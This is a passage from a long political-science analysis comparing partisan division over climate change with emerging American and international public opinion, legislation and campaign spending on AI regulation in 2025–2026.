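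Most Republicans favored nine of the 22 climate policies that Resources for the Future asked about, including planting trees and cutting power-plant emissions (61 percent). Only 6 percent favored a higher gasoline tax, but half of Democrats didn't favor it either. So a dislike of costly measures can't explain why so few Republicans treat climate change as a priority.

Opinions of the remedies also change. Between 2020 and 2024, Republican support for government efforts to generate more electricity from water, wind and sunlight fell from 75 to 54 percent, while Democratic support fell only from 93 to 86 percent. These energy sources did not become much more objectionable in four years, so Republicans may have turned against them because a Democratic president had promoted them.

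These explanations are compatible, and the timing suggests how they might fit together. Industry supplied arguments for doubt in the 1990s, but voters' views diverged quickly only after party leaders had visibly taken different sides. Dislike of regulation probably made Republicans more receptive to these arguments. The later rise in worry among Democrats needs a separate explanation. Opposition to Trump, worsening weather and new attention from Democratic politicians are all plausible causes, but the surveys cannot establish which mattered most.

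### Other countries

Other countries provide a check on explanations that depend on American history. Caldwell and colleagues used surveys from 36 countries, carried out in 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020, to measure how closely people's views of the climate matched the party they supported. Not every country took part each time. The measure is roughly

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{variance between the parties' average answers}}{\text{total variance of people's answers}}$$

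Suppose a country has two equally large parties, whose supporters rate the danger of climate change at 4.2 and 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each average is 0.5 from the overall mean of 3.7, so the variance between the parties is 0.25. If the total variance is 1.25, the score is 0.25 divided by 1.25, or 0.2, so party accounts for a fifth of the variance in people's answers. The score rises if the averages move apart or if each party's supporters agree more among themselves. Caldwell and colleagues adjust it slightly because having more parties would otherwise inflate it.

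Party became a stronger predictor of concern about climate change in 14 countries. Five were English-speaking (the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain), and nine were in Western Europe, including Germany, France, Norway and Sweden. The increase was steepest in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, where party came to predict people's concern about the climate better than their views on economic policy. In the other 22 countries, including Japan, Mexico, Chile and most of Central and Eastern Europe, party predicted little of this concern at either the start or the end of the period.

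The United States is therefore extreme but not unique, contrary to some earlier research. Speaking English doesn't explain this either, because Ireland was among the 22.

Party systems help explain what people disagree about. In the five English-speaking countries that divided along party lines, supporters of the main parties differed mostly over how dangerous climate change is. In Western Europe, party predicted whether people would accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment better than it predicted their views of the danger. Supporters of green parties and right-wing populist parties seem to account for most of that division. Where small parties can win seats, voters with strong views on the climate can join one, and the large parties have less need to take opposite sides. In a two-party system, the same disagreement is more likely to divide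 the parties that alternate in government.

A dispute over costs may be easier to settle than one over whether the danger exists. In September 2023, for example, the British government said it remained committed to tackling climate change but delayed several measures because of their cost, so opponents could at least argue with it about the expense.

A country can divide along party lines over climate change without a large fossil-fuel industry, and having one is not enough to cause a division. The United States, Australia, Canada and Norway produce a lot of fossil fuel and divided. Switzerland, Sweden and Finland also divided, though they produce hardly any oil, gas or coal. Russia, Mexico and South Africa produce a great deal and did not divide. Where powerful companies and many workers have something to lose, the industry may deepen a division if one of the competing parties takes its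 side.

Caldwell and colleagues also tested the idea that climate divides voters because right-wing parties attract people who believe in free markets and dislike government intervention. If so, views on climate should have become tied to economic views as quickly as to party. This happened in the United States, and roughly in Canada and Spain. In most of the other countries, the link with party grew considerably faster than the link with economic views. Free-market beliefs may therefore partly explain the divide in the United States, but most of the other countries that divided must have had additional reasons.

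The divisions grew because existing disagreements had come to follow party lines, which is partisan sorting. The growth had little to do with changes in a country's average level of concern or in how much its people disagreed overall. The surveys end in 2020, so they can't show whether later fights over energy prices and heating rules have divided more countries.

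## Where the parties stand on advanced AI

In 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI, though they have been far apart on climate change for more than a decade. Majorities of both parties now want stricter rules for AI. They differ more over how fast it should develop, and in the past two years they have also come to disagree about whether to trust the companies building it.

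### Concern

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By June 2025 the gap had disappeared, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats giving that answer.

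The gap closed within two years, during which Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. Supporters of the party in power tend to worry less about the country's problems, so the convergence may have as much to do with the presidency as with AI.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar balance among 2,519 adults in October 2025. Forty-nine percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The difference by age was larger. Fifty-seven percent of people aged 18 to 25 gave that answer, compared with 44 percent of those 65 or older.

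Democrats and Republicans still had similar views of AI in 2026. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. In the summer survey, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both figures were slightly lower than in the winter, and the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

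### Speed and regulation

The parties disagree more about the pace of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of adults thought so in late September, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. AP-NORC (2026) puts the margins of error at 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, which makes the margin for the gap between them

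$$\sqrt{4.3^2 + 4.7^2} \approx 6.4$$

The true gap was therefore probably between about 16 and 28 points.

Yet similar shares of both parties considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. People who share these goals can still disagree about AI's speed if some think the goals are achievable at the present pace. A 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque told Ortutay and Sanders that she had "all the normal concerns" about AI, but that its speed didn't bother her.

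Most people in both parties want more regulation. In Annenberg's surveys, these were the shares who said the government had done too little to regulate AI:

| | February–March 2026 (%) | June–July 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 77 | 80 |
| Independents | 61 | 61 |
| Republicans | 53 | 58 |

The Republican increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation in the first half of the year. In early October, 80 percent of Democratic voters and 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter rules in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Penta Group's *Both parties agree on AI just not why* reports a smaller gap, 12 points, on one measure aimed at advanced AI, which would require a safety review before companies release new models.

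These gaps are much smaller than the one over whether the government is doing enough about climate change.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Issue ownership is a party's lasting reputation for caring about an issue and handling it better than its rival. Polls from September 2026 seem to disagree about which party owns AI. Republicans led by 2 points in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported "a significant advantage" for Democrats. AP-NORC found the parties nearly tied, and more people trusted neither party than trusted either one.

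Much of the disagreement between polls comes from the answer options they offered. The table adds three other polls, from Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Fox News (2026), and NBC News (reported in Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*). The last column counts only people who chose a party.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Other answers (%) | Democratic share of those choosing a party (%) |
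|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19 | 20 | 33 neither, 24 about the same | 49 |
| Fox News, April | 51 | 46 | – | 53 |
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | 40 | 42 | – | 49 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 23 | 21 | 39 neither, nearly 20 both equally | 52 |
| Quinnipiac, published September 29 | 42 | 29 | 13 no difference, 16 no opinion | 59 |

Among people who chose a party, the AP-NORC and New York Times/Siena polls both found an almost even split, though their results look very different. Most people without a firm view choose "neither" when a poll offers it, but without that option many of them pick a party, perhaps the one they usually vote for.

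That doesn't explain why Quinnipiac and Rasmussen found Democrats clearly ahead. Timing might be part of the reason. The Times published its poll only a day after Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", so most of its interviews must have come before the remark, while Rasmussen's came afterwards. But AP-NORC also did its interviews afterwards and found no clear advantage for either party. The samples differed too, since Rasmussen interviewed likely voters and AP-NORC interviewed all adults.

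Quinnipiac's result may reflect the Democrats' general popularity that month. They led by 13 points on AI, but they also led by 12 points in voting intentions for the House and were ahead on all seven issues in the poll. Sixteen percent of voters had no opinion about which party was better on AI, compared with 4 to 6 percent on the other issues.

Neither party seems to have a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party would handle it better, and roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither. In the Fox News poll, which pushed people to choose a party, 13 percent of Republicans chose the Democrats.

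### Trust in AI companies and in the government

Republicans and Democrats have quickly diverged in their views of some AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, even though the company had clashed with the Trump administration over its refusal to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Either few Republicans had heard of the dispute, or it didn't much affect their view of the company.

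Pew's figures show what has happened more clearly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the shares of people with little or no confidence in two institutions:

| | Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |
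| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |

Overall distrust of companies did not change, but a 1-point gap between the parties became a 12-point gap in the other direction. This is an example of partisan sorting, and most of it probably came from people changing their minds about the companies, since two years is a short time for many people to switch parties.

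The reversal on government probably happened because a Democratic administration would have done the regulating in 2024, while a Republican one would in 2026. Many Democrats still trust regulators elsewhere. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54 percent of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent who trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union.

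A Democrat can want much stricter AI rules while doubting that the current administration would write good ones. A Republican who trusts the administration may see less need for new rules. That trust could explain some of the partisan gap on regulation, even if Democrats and Republicans think AI is equally dangerous.

### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how American state legislators handled AI before it had an obvious partisan meaning. They propose four "partisan triggers", any of which can turn a new issue into a dispute between the parties:

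1. How people define the problem. Legislators who agree that an algorithm is too secretive may split when someone calls it racist.
2. Which policy tools they propose. A duty to notify people is less divisive than a new agency or a reporting requirement.
3. Who takes part. Legislators may see academics as neutral, but associate business lobbies and civil rights groups with one party.
4. Which established policy field the issue joins. Insurance and criminal justice, for example, already have their own lobbyists and party positions.

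Supporters of a bill can sometimes choose the field in which to pursue it, and Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

Researchers emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. Sixty-five percent of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom wanted looser oversight or only industry self-regulation. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the groups worth listening to.

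The survey's response rate was below 2 percent, so the legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI. Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans responded, so a gap of less than about 18 points could be due to chance. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the parties agree, though the large gap on formal regulation is harder to dismiss.

The legislative debates partly support the survey. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill about algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Its sponsor first wanted to require proof that the algorithms were free of bias, and opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem. Supporters then dropped that requirement and argued for transparency, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The same year, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a rule requiring employers to tell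 applicants when AI analyzes their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race.

Two Colorado bills allow a closer comparison. In 2021, legislators voted along party lines to pass a law on discrimination in insurance pricing. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had testified for it, insurers and chambers of commerce had opposed it or sought major changes, and no academics had testified. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition imposed stricter rules but attracted more Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance law. Six academics had testified for it. Because the bills also differed in subject, it isn't clear how much the academics' testimony mattered.

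All four cases are laws that passed, and the bills that failed may have been more partisan. The four laws also concern ordinary uses of AI and date from years when few legislators had heard warnings about human extinction. Losing control of AI is a new problem with no party history. If the triggers work the same way for catastrophic risks, legislators should find it easier to agree that losing control would be a disaster than to agree on a federal agency to prevent it.

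### Jobs, data centers and loss of control

Annenberg's surveys allow a rough test of the idea that AI divides people when it touches an older party dispute. They asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. These are the shares who expected a negative effect in nine of them:

| Area | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
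| The environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| The economy* | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Household utility costs* | 45 | 31 | 14 |
| Accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Personal privacy | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Mental health* | 52 | 46 | 6 |
| Medical research* | 17 | 13 | 4 |

*\* Asked in February–March 2026; the others in June–July.*

The gap was widest on the environment, which the parties were already fighting over, and smaller on children's safety, where legislators from both parties have worked together. This fits what Jacobson and colleagues would predict. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points, so the order of neighboring rows means little. The result for the economy may also partly reflect Democrats' pessimism about it under a Republican president.

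Data centers are unusual because Republicans have moved toward the Democratic position. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a new data center nearby rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52 to 18 percent.

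But only 43 percent of Republican voters told Reuters/Ipsos they supported limits on building data centers, compared with 69 percent of Democrats. The polls aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that voters who don't want a data center next door disagree about whether the government should restrict construction, with some Republicans opposed.

The UMass respondents who objected to a data center gave reasons such as natural resource use, local disruption and utility bills, which have little to do with long-term catastrophe, though some also distrusted AI in general.

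Fear of an AI catastrophe is widespread, but pollsters have published less about how it varies by party. Reuters/Ipsos found that 62 percent of voters worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, close to the result of the Politico poll that Goddard describes. Neither figure is broken down by party. The closest evidence is AP-NORC's finding that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, though people can want that without thinking that loss of control is likely.

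More people worry about jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent called AI a threat to American workers. A person can have both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up *The Terminator*.

### President Trump's statements

In the fall of 2026, Trump sent Republicans different messages about the dangers of AI. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Rothschild reports that he attacked "doomers" online the same week. By the end of the month, he had announced a voluntary agreement for leading AI companies to follow safety principles. On October 4, he created a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

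In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

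The polls show no drop in Republican support for caution in mid-September, when one would be expected if Republicans were following these cues closely. On September 15 and 16, 73 percent of Republican likely voters prioritized safety over innovation, according to *Trump and AI*. Later that month, 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and in early October 61 percent of Republican voters supported stricter rules. A third of them also said the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough.

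These polls used different questions, though, and none repeated a question before and after the "hoax" remark, so a fall of several points could have gone unnoticed. They were also all conducted before November, so they can't show whether Republicans became more favorable to regulation when Trump's tone softened.

Many Republicans may not have known where Trump stood on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of them approved of his overall performance, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, and 42 percent were unsure. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42 percent said innovation, 28 percent said safety and 30 percent didn't know. Trump's cues can't influence people who haven't received them, and his position was hard to follow because he called the danger a hoax one month and welcomed guardrails two months later.

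Trump may also have been responding to voters. When Annenberg surveyed Republicans in the summer, most already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and Trump set up the task force about a month before the midterm elections. Annenberg could learn more by surveying the same people again, since it has their answers from before September.

### Divisions within the parties and the labels people use

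Each party has prominent people on both sides of the argument about AI. Tech Brew describes a populist wing of the Republican Party at odds with the party's allies in Silicon Valley. Trump promotes AI and data centers, while his ally Steve Bannon has called for federal action, as has Senator Bernie Sanders on the left. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a proposal to restrict the states' power to regulate AI.

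Loyalty to Trump seems to affect Republican voters' views somewhat. The strongest supporters of the MAGA movement were more receptive to a data center in their community than Republicans as a whole, though more of them still opposed one (42 percent) than favored one (25 percent).

Democrats disagree over how far to restrict the AI industry and how closely to work with it. In January 2026, 11 advocacy groups wrote to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urging him to break clearly with Trump's deregulation. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the leaders of the party's new House commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies. Sanders, who usually votes with the Democrats, has proposed a halt to new data centers. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause, and the progressive state senator Kristen Gonzalez is campaigning to extend it (Axios, *AI scrambles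 the political map*, 2026).

Politicians have also worked across party lines on related subjects. Lawfare notes that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Josh Hawley worked together on limiting the market power of technology companies, as did the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn on children's online safety. As long as such alliances last, voters in both parties will hear warnings from their own politicians. In Zaller's model, that keeps attentive Democrats and Republicans from diverging in their opinions.

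The group labels used in debates about AI don't match the parties. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. An "accelerationist" wants to develop AI as fast as possible, and some proudly call themselves that. Both labels cover a wide range of views. Opponents may call a researcher a "doomer" for putting the chance of disaster at 5 percent and wanting safety tests, even if the researcher is enthusiastic about most uses of AI.

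By Tajfel and Turner's reasoning, such labels could make people less open to evidence, because changing their estimate of a danger would mean leaving one group for another. This probably matters most among people who work on AI or argue about it online. Pollsters don't seem to have asked how many other Americans would use either label for themselves.

Labels like "doomer" could matter to more people if they became attached to parties. When a president uses the word as an insult, some of his supporters may learn that people like them don't worry about AI. So far the insult doesn't fit only one party, since those warning about AI include Bannon and the heads of some AI companies.

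### Other countries

AI doesn't appear to be a left-right issue in most of the world. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulation was strong in every country and highest in China, Britain and the United States. People on the left were no more likely to support it than people on the right.

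The researchers also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred. Each put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so they could estimate the effect of each one separately. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China, where it wasn't statistically significant. Left-right ideology made no difference here either.

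People with high levels of education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. If politicians mostly listen to such people, they may underestimate how cautious the public is.

The lack of an ideological divide seems to conflict with the roughly 20-point gap between American parties on regulation. But Lundgren and Tallberg pooled the seven countries when they tested ideology, so a divide in the United States could disappear in the average. They also measured ideology rather than party, and an American conservative who likes Trump may respond to cues that a British conservative does not hear. The survey is good evidence that the left and right do not have to disagree about AI, but weaker evidence about whether Americans are starting to.

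### Whether AI is dividing voters by party

American voters have split by party on whether they trust AI companies, but not on how concerned they are about AI in general. The evidence on regulation is harder to interpret. The partisan gap of roughly 20 points is smaller than today's gaps on climate change but larger than the average gap on climate questions in 2007, early in the climate dispute.

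Most Republicans and most Democrats support regulation. With support at 80 percent in one party and 61 percent in the other, a law could appeal to both parties' voters. That would not be so if support were 60 and 41 percent, even though the gap would be the same size. Republicans also showed no sign of moving away from regulation in the first half of 2026, though four months is too short to establish a trend.

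Fear that humans will lose control of AI is probably less partisan than worry about jobs or the environment, because neither party has long championed it. But it could become partisan even if nobody changes their mind about the danger, because voters already disagree by party about the companies that build AI and the government that would regulate it, and any serious plan to prevent a catastrophe would have to rely on at least one of them.

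## What partisan attention does to policy priorities

In 1997, when Democratic and Republican voters still had similar views of climate change, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against the main terms of a treaty to slow it. In 2022, when those voters' views were far apart, Congress passed the country's most important climate law. Agreement between the parties is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for action on a long-term risk. But division affects which party acts, what kind of law it can pass and how long the law lasts.

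### How attention reaches the agenda

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1993) argues that governments leave most issues to small groups of specialists, officials and lobbyists, who change policy a little at a time. When public attention rises sharply, presidents and party leaders take over, and policy can change a lot in a few months. A neglected risk may therefore need public attention to get more than minor policy changes, but that attention also shifts decisions about it to politicians who are trying to beat the other party.

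Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads? Who Follows?*, compared what members of Congress and the public discussed on Twitter in 2013 and 2014. Politicians were more likely to follow the public's interests than to lead them, and they followed their own supporters more than everyone else. This is evidence about timing, and tweeting about an issue takes much less effort than legislating on it. But if lawmakers mainly watch their supporters, the national average level of concern about an issue is a poor guide to whether they will work on it. Far more Democrats than Republicans call climate change a top priority, so the two parties' politicians hear very different levels of concern from their supporters.

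A party that keeps working on an issue gets a reputation for it. Americans see Democrats as better on the environment, health care and poverty, and Republicans as better on crime, defense and terrorism, according to *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era*. Egan (2013), in *Partisan Priorities*, found that this issue ownership reflects parties' priorities. When in power, parties pass laws and spend money on the issues they own, but they don't perform better on them or offer more popular policies. They also tend to be most rigid on those issues, so their politicians often ignore what citizens want.

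Health care shows how rigidity can defeat the plans of the party that owns an issue. Labor unions, which Egan calls the issue's "ideological gatekeeper", helped kill a national insurance plan in the 1970s because it didn't go far enough, even though Senator Edward Kennedy had cosponsored it. Similar complaints split liberal support for Bill Clinton's plan in the 1990s.

One party can come to own a risk even when there is broad agreement about it. According to a review of Egan's book by the blogger edwinckler, parties can own only issues on which most people share the goal but disagree about how much to do. Keeping AI under human control is one such issue.

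A party's ownership of an issue is correlated with lawmaking on it, but the reputation may not cause the laws, since the interest groups allied with the party could produce both. Green and Jennings argue that governments pursue their own issues less when they respond closely to the public's priorities, have a strong electoral mandate, or share power with the other party. They tested this on American and British laws and on the speeches in which governments set out their plans. The evidence was strongest in the US president's State of the Union address, which needs nobody else's consent.

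Primaries and donors can also push politicians toward their own side's priorities. In a hypothetical district that one party always wins, 300,000 people might vote in November but only 60,000 in that party's primary, so about 30,000 could choose the member of Congress. Primary voters tend to follow politics closely, and in Zaller's model such people are the most likely to have learned their party's position. Donors may be able to influence a politician just by threatening to fund a challenger.

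### The votes a law needs

American rules give the minority party several chances to block a law, but some routes are easier than others.

| Route | Who has to agree | Main limit | Climate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | Hardest to pass | Kyoto Protocol |
| Ordinary law | House majority, usually 60 of 100 senators, and the president | Minority party can usually block it | 2009–10 cap-and-trade bill |
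| Budget reconciliation | Majorities in both chambers and the president | Taxes and spending only | 2022 climate law and its 2025 partial repeal |
| Executive action | President | Next president can reverse it | Obama's limits on power plants |

Congress can pass a law over a president's veto, but that takes two-thirds of both chambers.

James Curry and Frances Lee studied how often majority parties in Congress pass laws without the other party's support. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), which covers laws from 1973 to 2016, they found that laws still passed with nearly as much bipartisan support as in the 1970s, even though the parties had become much more united. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), they report that majority parties fail to enact about half of their stated priorities, and that their success rate has not improved.

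These findings cover only laws that passed. An issue too divisive for a deal produces no law to count, so a high share of bipartisan laws doesn't mean that a bipartisan law is possible on every issue.

Congress still reached a bipartisan agreement on part of climate policy in December 2020, when voters were as divided as ever. It ordered an 85 percent cut in hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The sponsors were a Republican from Louisiana and a Democrat from Delaware, the manufacturers wanted the law, and congressional leaders put it in a huge spending bill. President Trump signed it, and few voters noticed.

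### Climate law from 1997 to 2025

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, wrote the resolution that the Senate passed by 95 to 0. It opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit emissions from rich countries but not from developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol, which negotiators completed five months later, set no limits for developing countries, and Clinton never asked the Senate to approve it. Senators from both parties had agreed on which terms they would reject, but this consensus did not help cut emissions.

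In 2009, Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress and tried to pass a national cap-and-trade law. The House approved it 219 to 212. More than one in six Democrats voted no, and eight Republicans voted yes. If those eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed 211 to 220.

The Senate had already voted 67 to 31 against using budget reconciliation for cap-and-trade, so the bill's supporters needed 60 votes. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, write that the negotiations were as much about satisfying doubtful Democrats as about overcoming Republicans. Senate leaders gave up on the bill in 2010. For the next decade, federal climate policy depended mainly on the president. Barack Obama issued rules, Donald Trump overturned many of them, and Joe Biden reversed course again.

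The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidized clean energy instead of charging for emissions, so Democrats could use reconciliation. They needed all 50 of their senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Joe Manchin of West Virginia won concessions that environmental-justice groups opposed, but those groups' allies in Congress voted for the law anyway. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2022 that American emissions in 2030 would be 32 to 42 percent below their 2005 level with the law, and 24 to 35 percent below without it.

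Egan and Mullin argue that polarization helped unite Democrats on climate change, which made the party willing to spend political capital on it. Democrats had lost seats in places that depended on coal and oil and gained them in districts with many educated professionals. Unions and environmental groups quarreled less, and campaigners had moved from persuading skeptical lawmakers to mobilizing voters who were already concerned.

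We can't tell from two bills how much of the difference in outcome came from party unity. The 2009 bill would have raised energy prices, while the 2022 law handed out money, which is easier to vote for in any party. But Democrats had far fewer seats to spare in 2022, and they would have failed again if they had been as divided as in 2009.

Republicans then used reconciliation to reduce support for clean energy. Their budget law of July 2025, which also needed a vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate, ended tax credits for electric cars within three months and cut short those for wind and solar power. It left most support for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries in place.

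Egan and Mullin had argued that Republican politicians would increasingly have to weigh their constituents' clean-energy jobs against the party's position, because Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas had 38 percent of the nation's clean-power capacity. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker to avoid a full repeal. But only two House Republicans voted against the final law in 2025, which also contained tax cuts that most of the party wanted. Local interests may have saved some credits, but wind and solar power, which those four states are known for, did worse than nuclear power.

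Partisan ownership of the climate issue produced a large law in 2022 that Republicans would not have supported, but its main provisions lasted only as long as Democrats could block a repeal. Some of the law's effects will outlast its subsidies, because factories and solar farms built in the three years after it passed will keep running.

The law phasing down hydrofluorocarbons has lasted better, and the 2025 budget law left the phase-down in place. Industry had wanted the phase-down in the first place and had little reason to seek its repeal, so the votes it got from both parties may not be why it survived. Bipartisan laws may last longer partly because they place fewer demands on powerful people.

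Egan and Mullin also expected less conflict over adapting to climate change than over preventing it. Heavily Republican counties have more property at severe risk of flood and fire, and a governor can build flood defenses without attributing the flooding to climate change. Ron DeSantis committed billions to wetlands and flood protection in Florida while blocking state and local policies to cut emissions. Attention to a nearby harm can cross party lines without leading to action on its long-term cause.

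### AI policy before the midterms

In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from the budget bill that would have penalized states for regulating AI. A few hours later, it passed the bill by one vote.

The vote makes senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Others wanted to protect children, musicians or states' rights. As in 1997, senators agreed on what to reject, but that doesn't show they would have agreed on a law to make AI safer.

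In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. Democrats governed both states. In Republican-governed Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights, but it did not pass in 2026, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Laws aimed at catastrophic risks from AI therefore began in Democratic states, even though voters in both parties favored stricter rules. California's governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, so Democratic control wasn't enough by itself.

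In December 2025, Trump tried to block state AI laws with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. His administration later turned to voluntary rules. On September 29, 2026, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

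The accord needed no votes in Congress, so party division couldn't block it. But a voluntary agreement is easy to abandon, and so is an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI the day he returned to office.

### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for each party (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so neither was trying to make AI a one-party cause. AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

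By late June, the supporters of regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a coauthor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had cosponsored the same act and supported a pause on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). An AI safety advocate told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. We can't know how the primary would have gone without the money, but the winner did not oppose regulation.

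Both networks reported high win rates in the primaries. Candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 25 of the 26 races decided by the time of a news story reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Such figures mean little if a group picks candidates who are going to win anyway. For example, White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

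In November, AI groups spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It was the most they spent on any competitive general-election race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Republicans did badly overall that year, so these losses don't show that voters were punishing candidates for support from AI groups.

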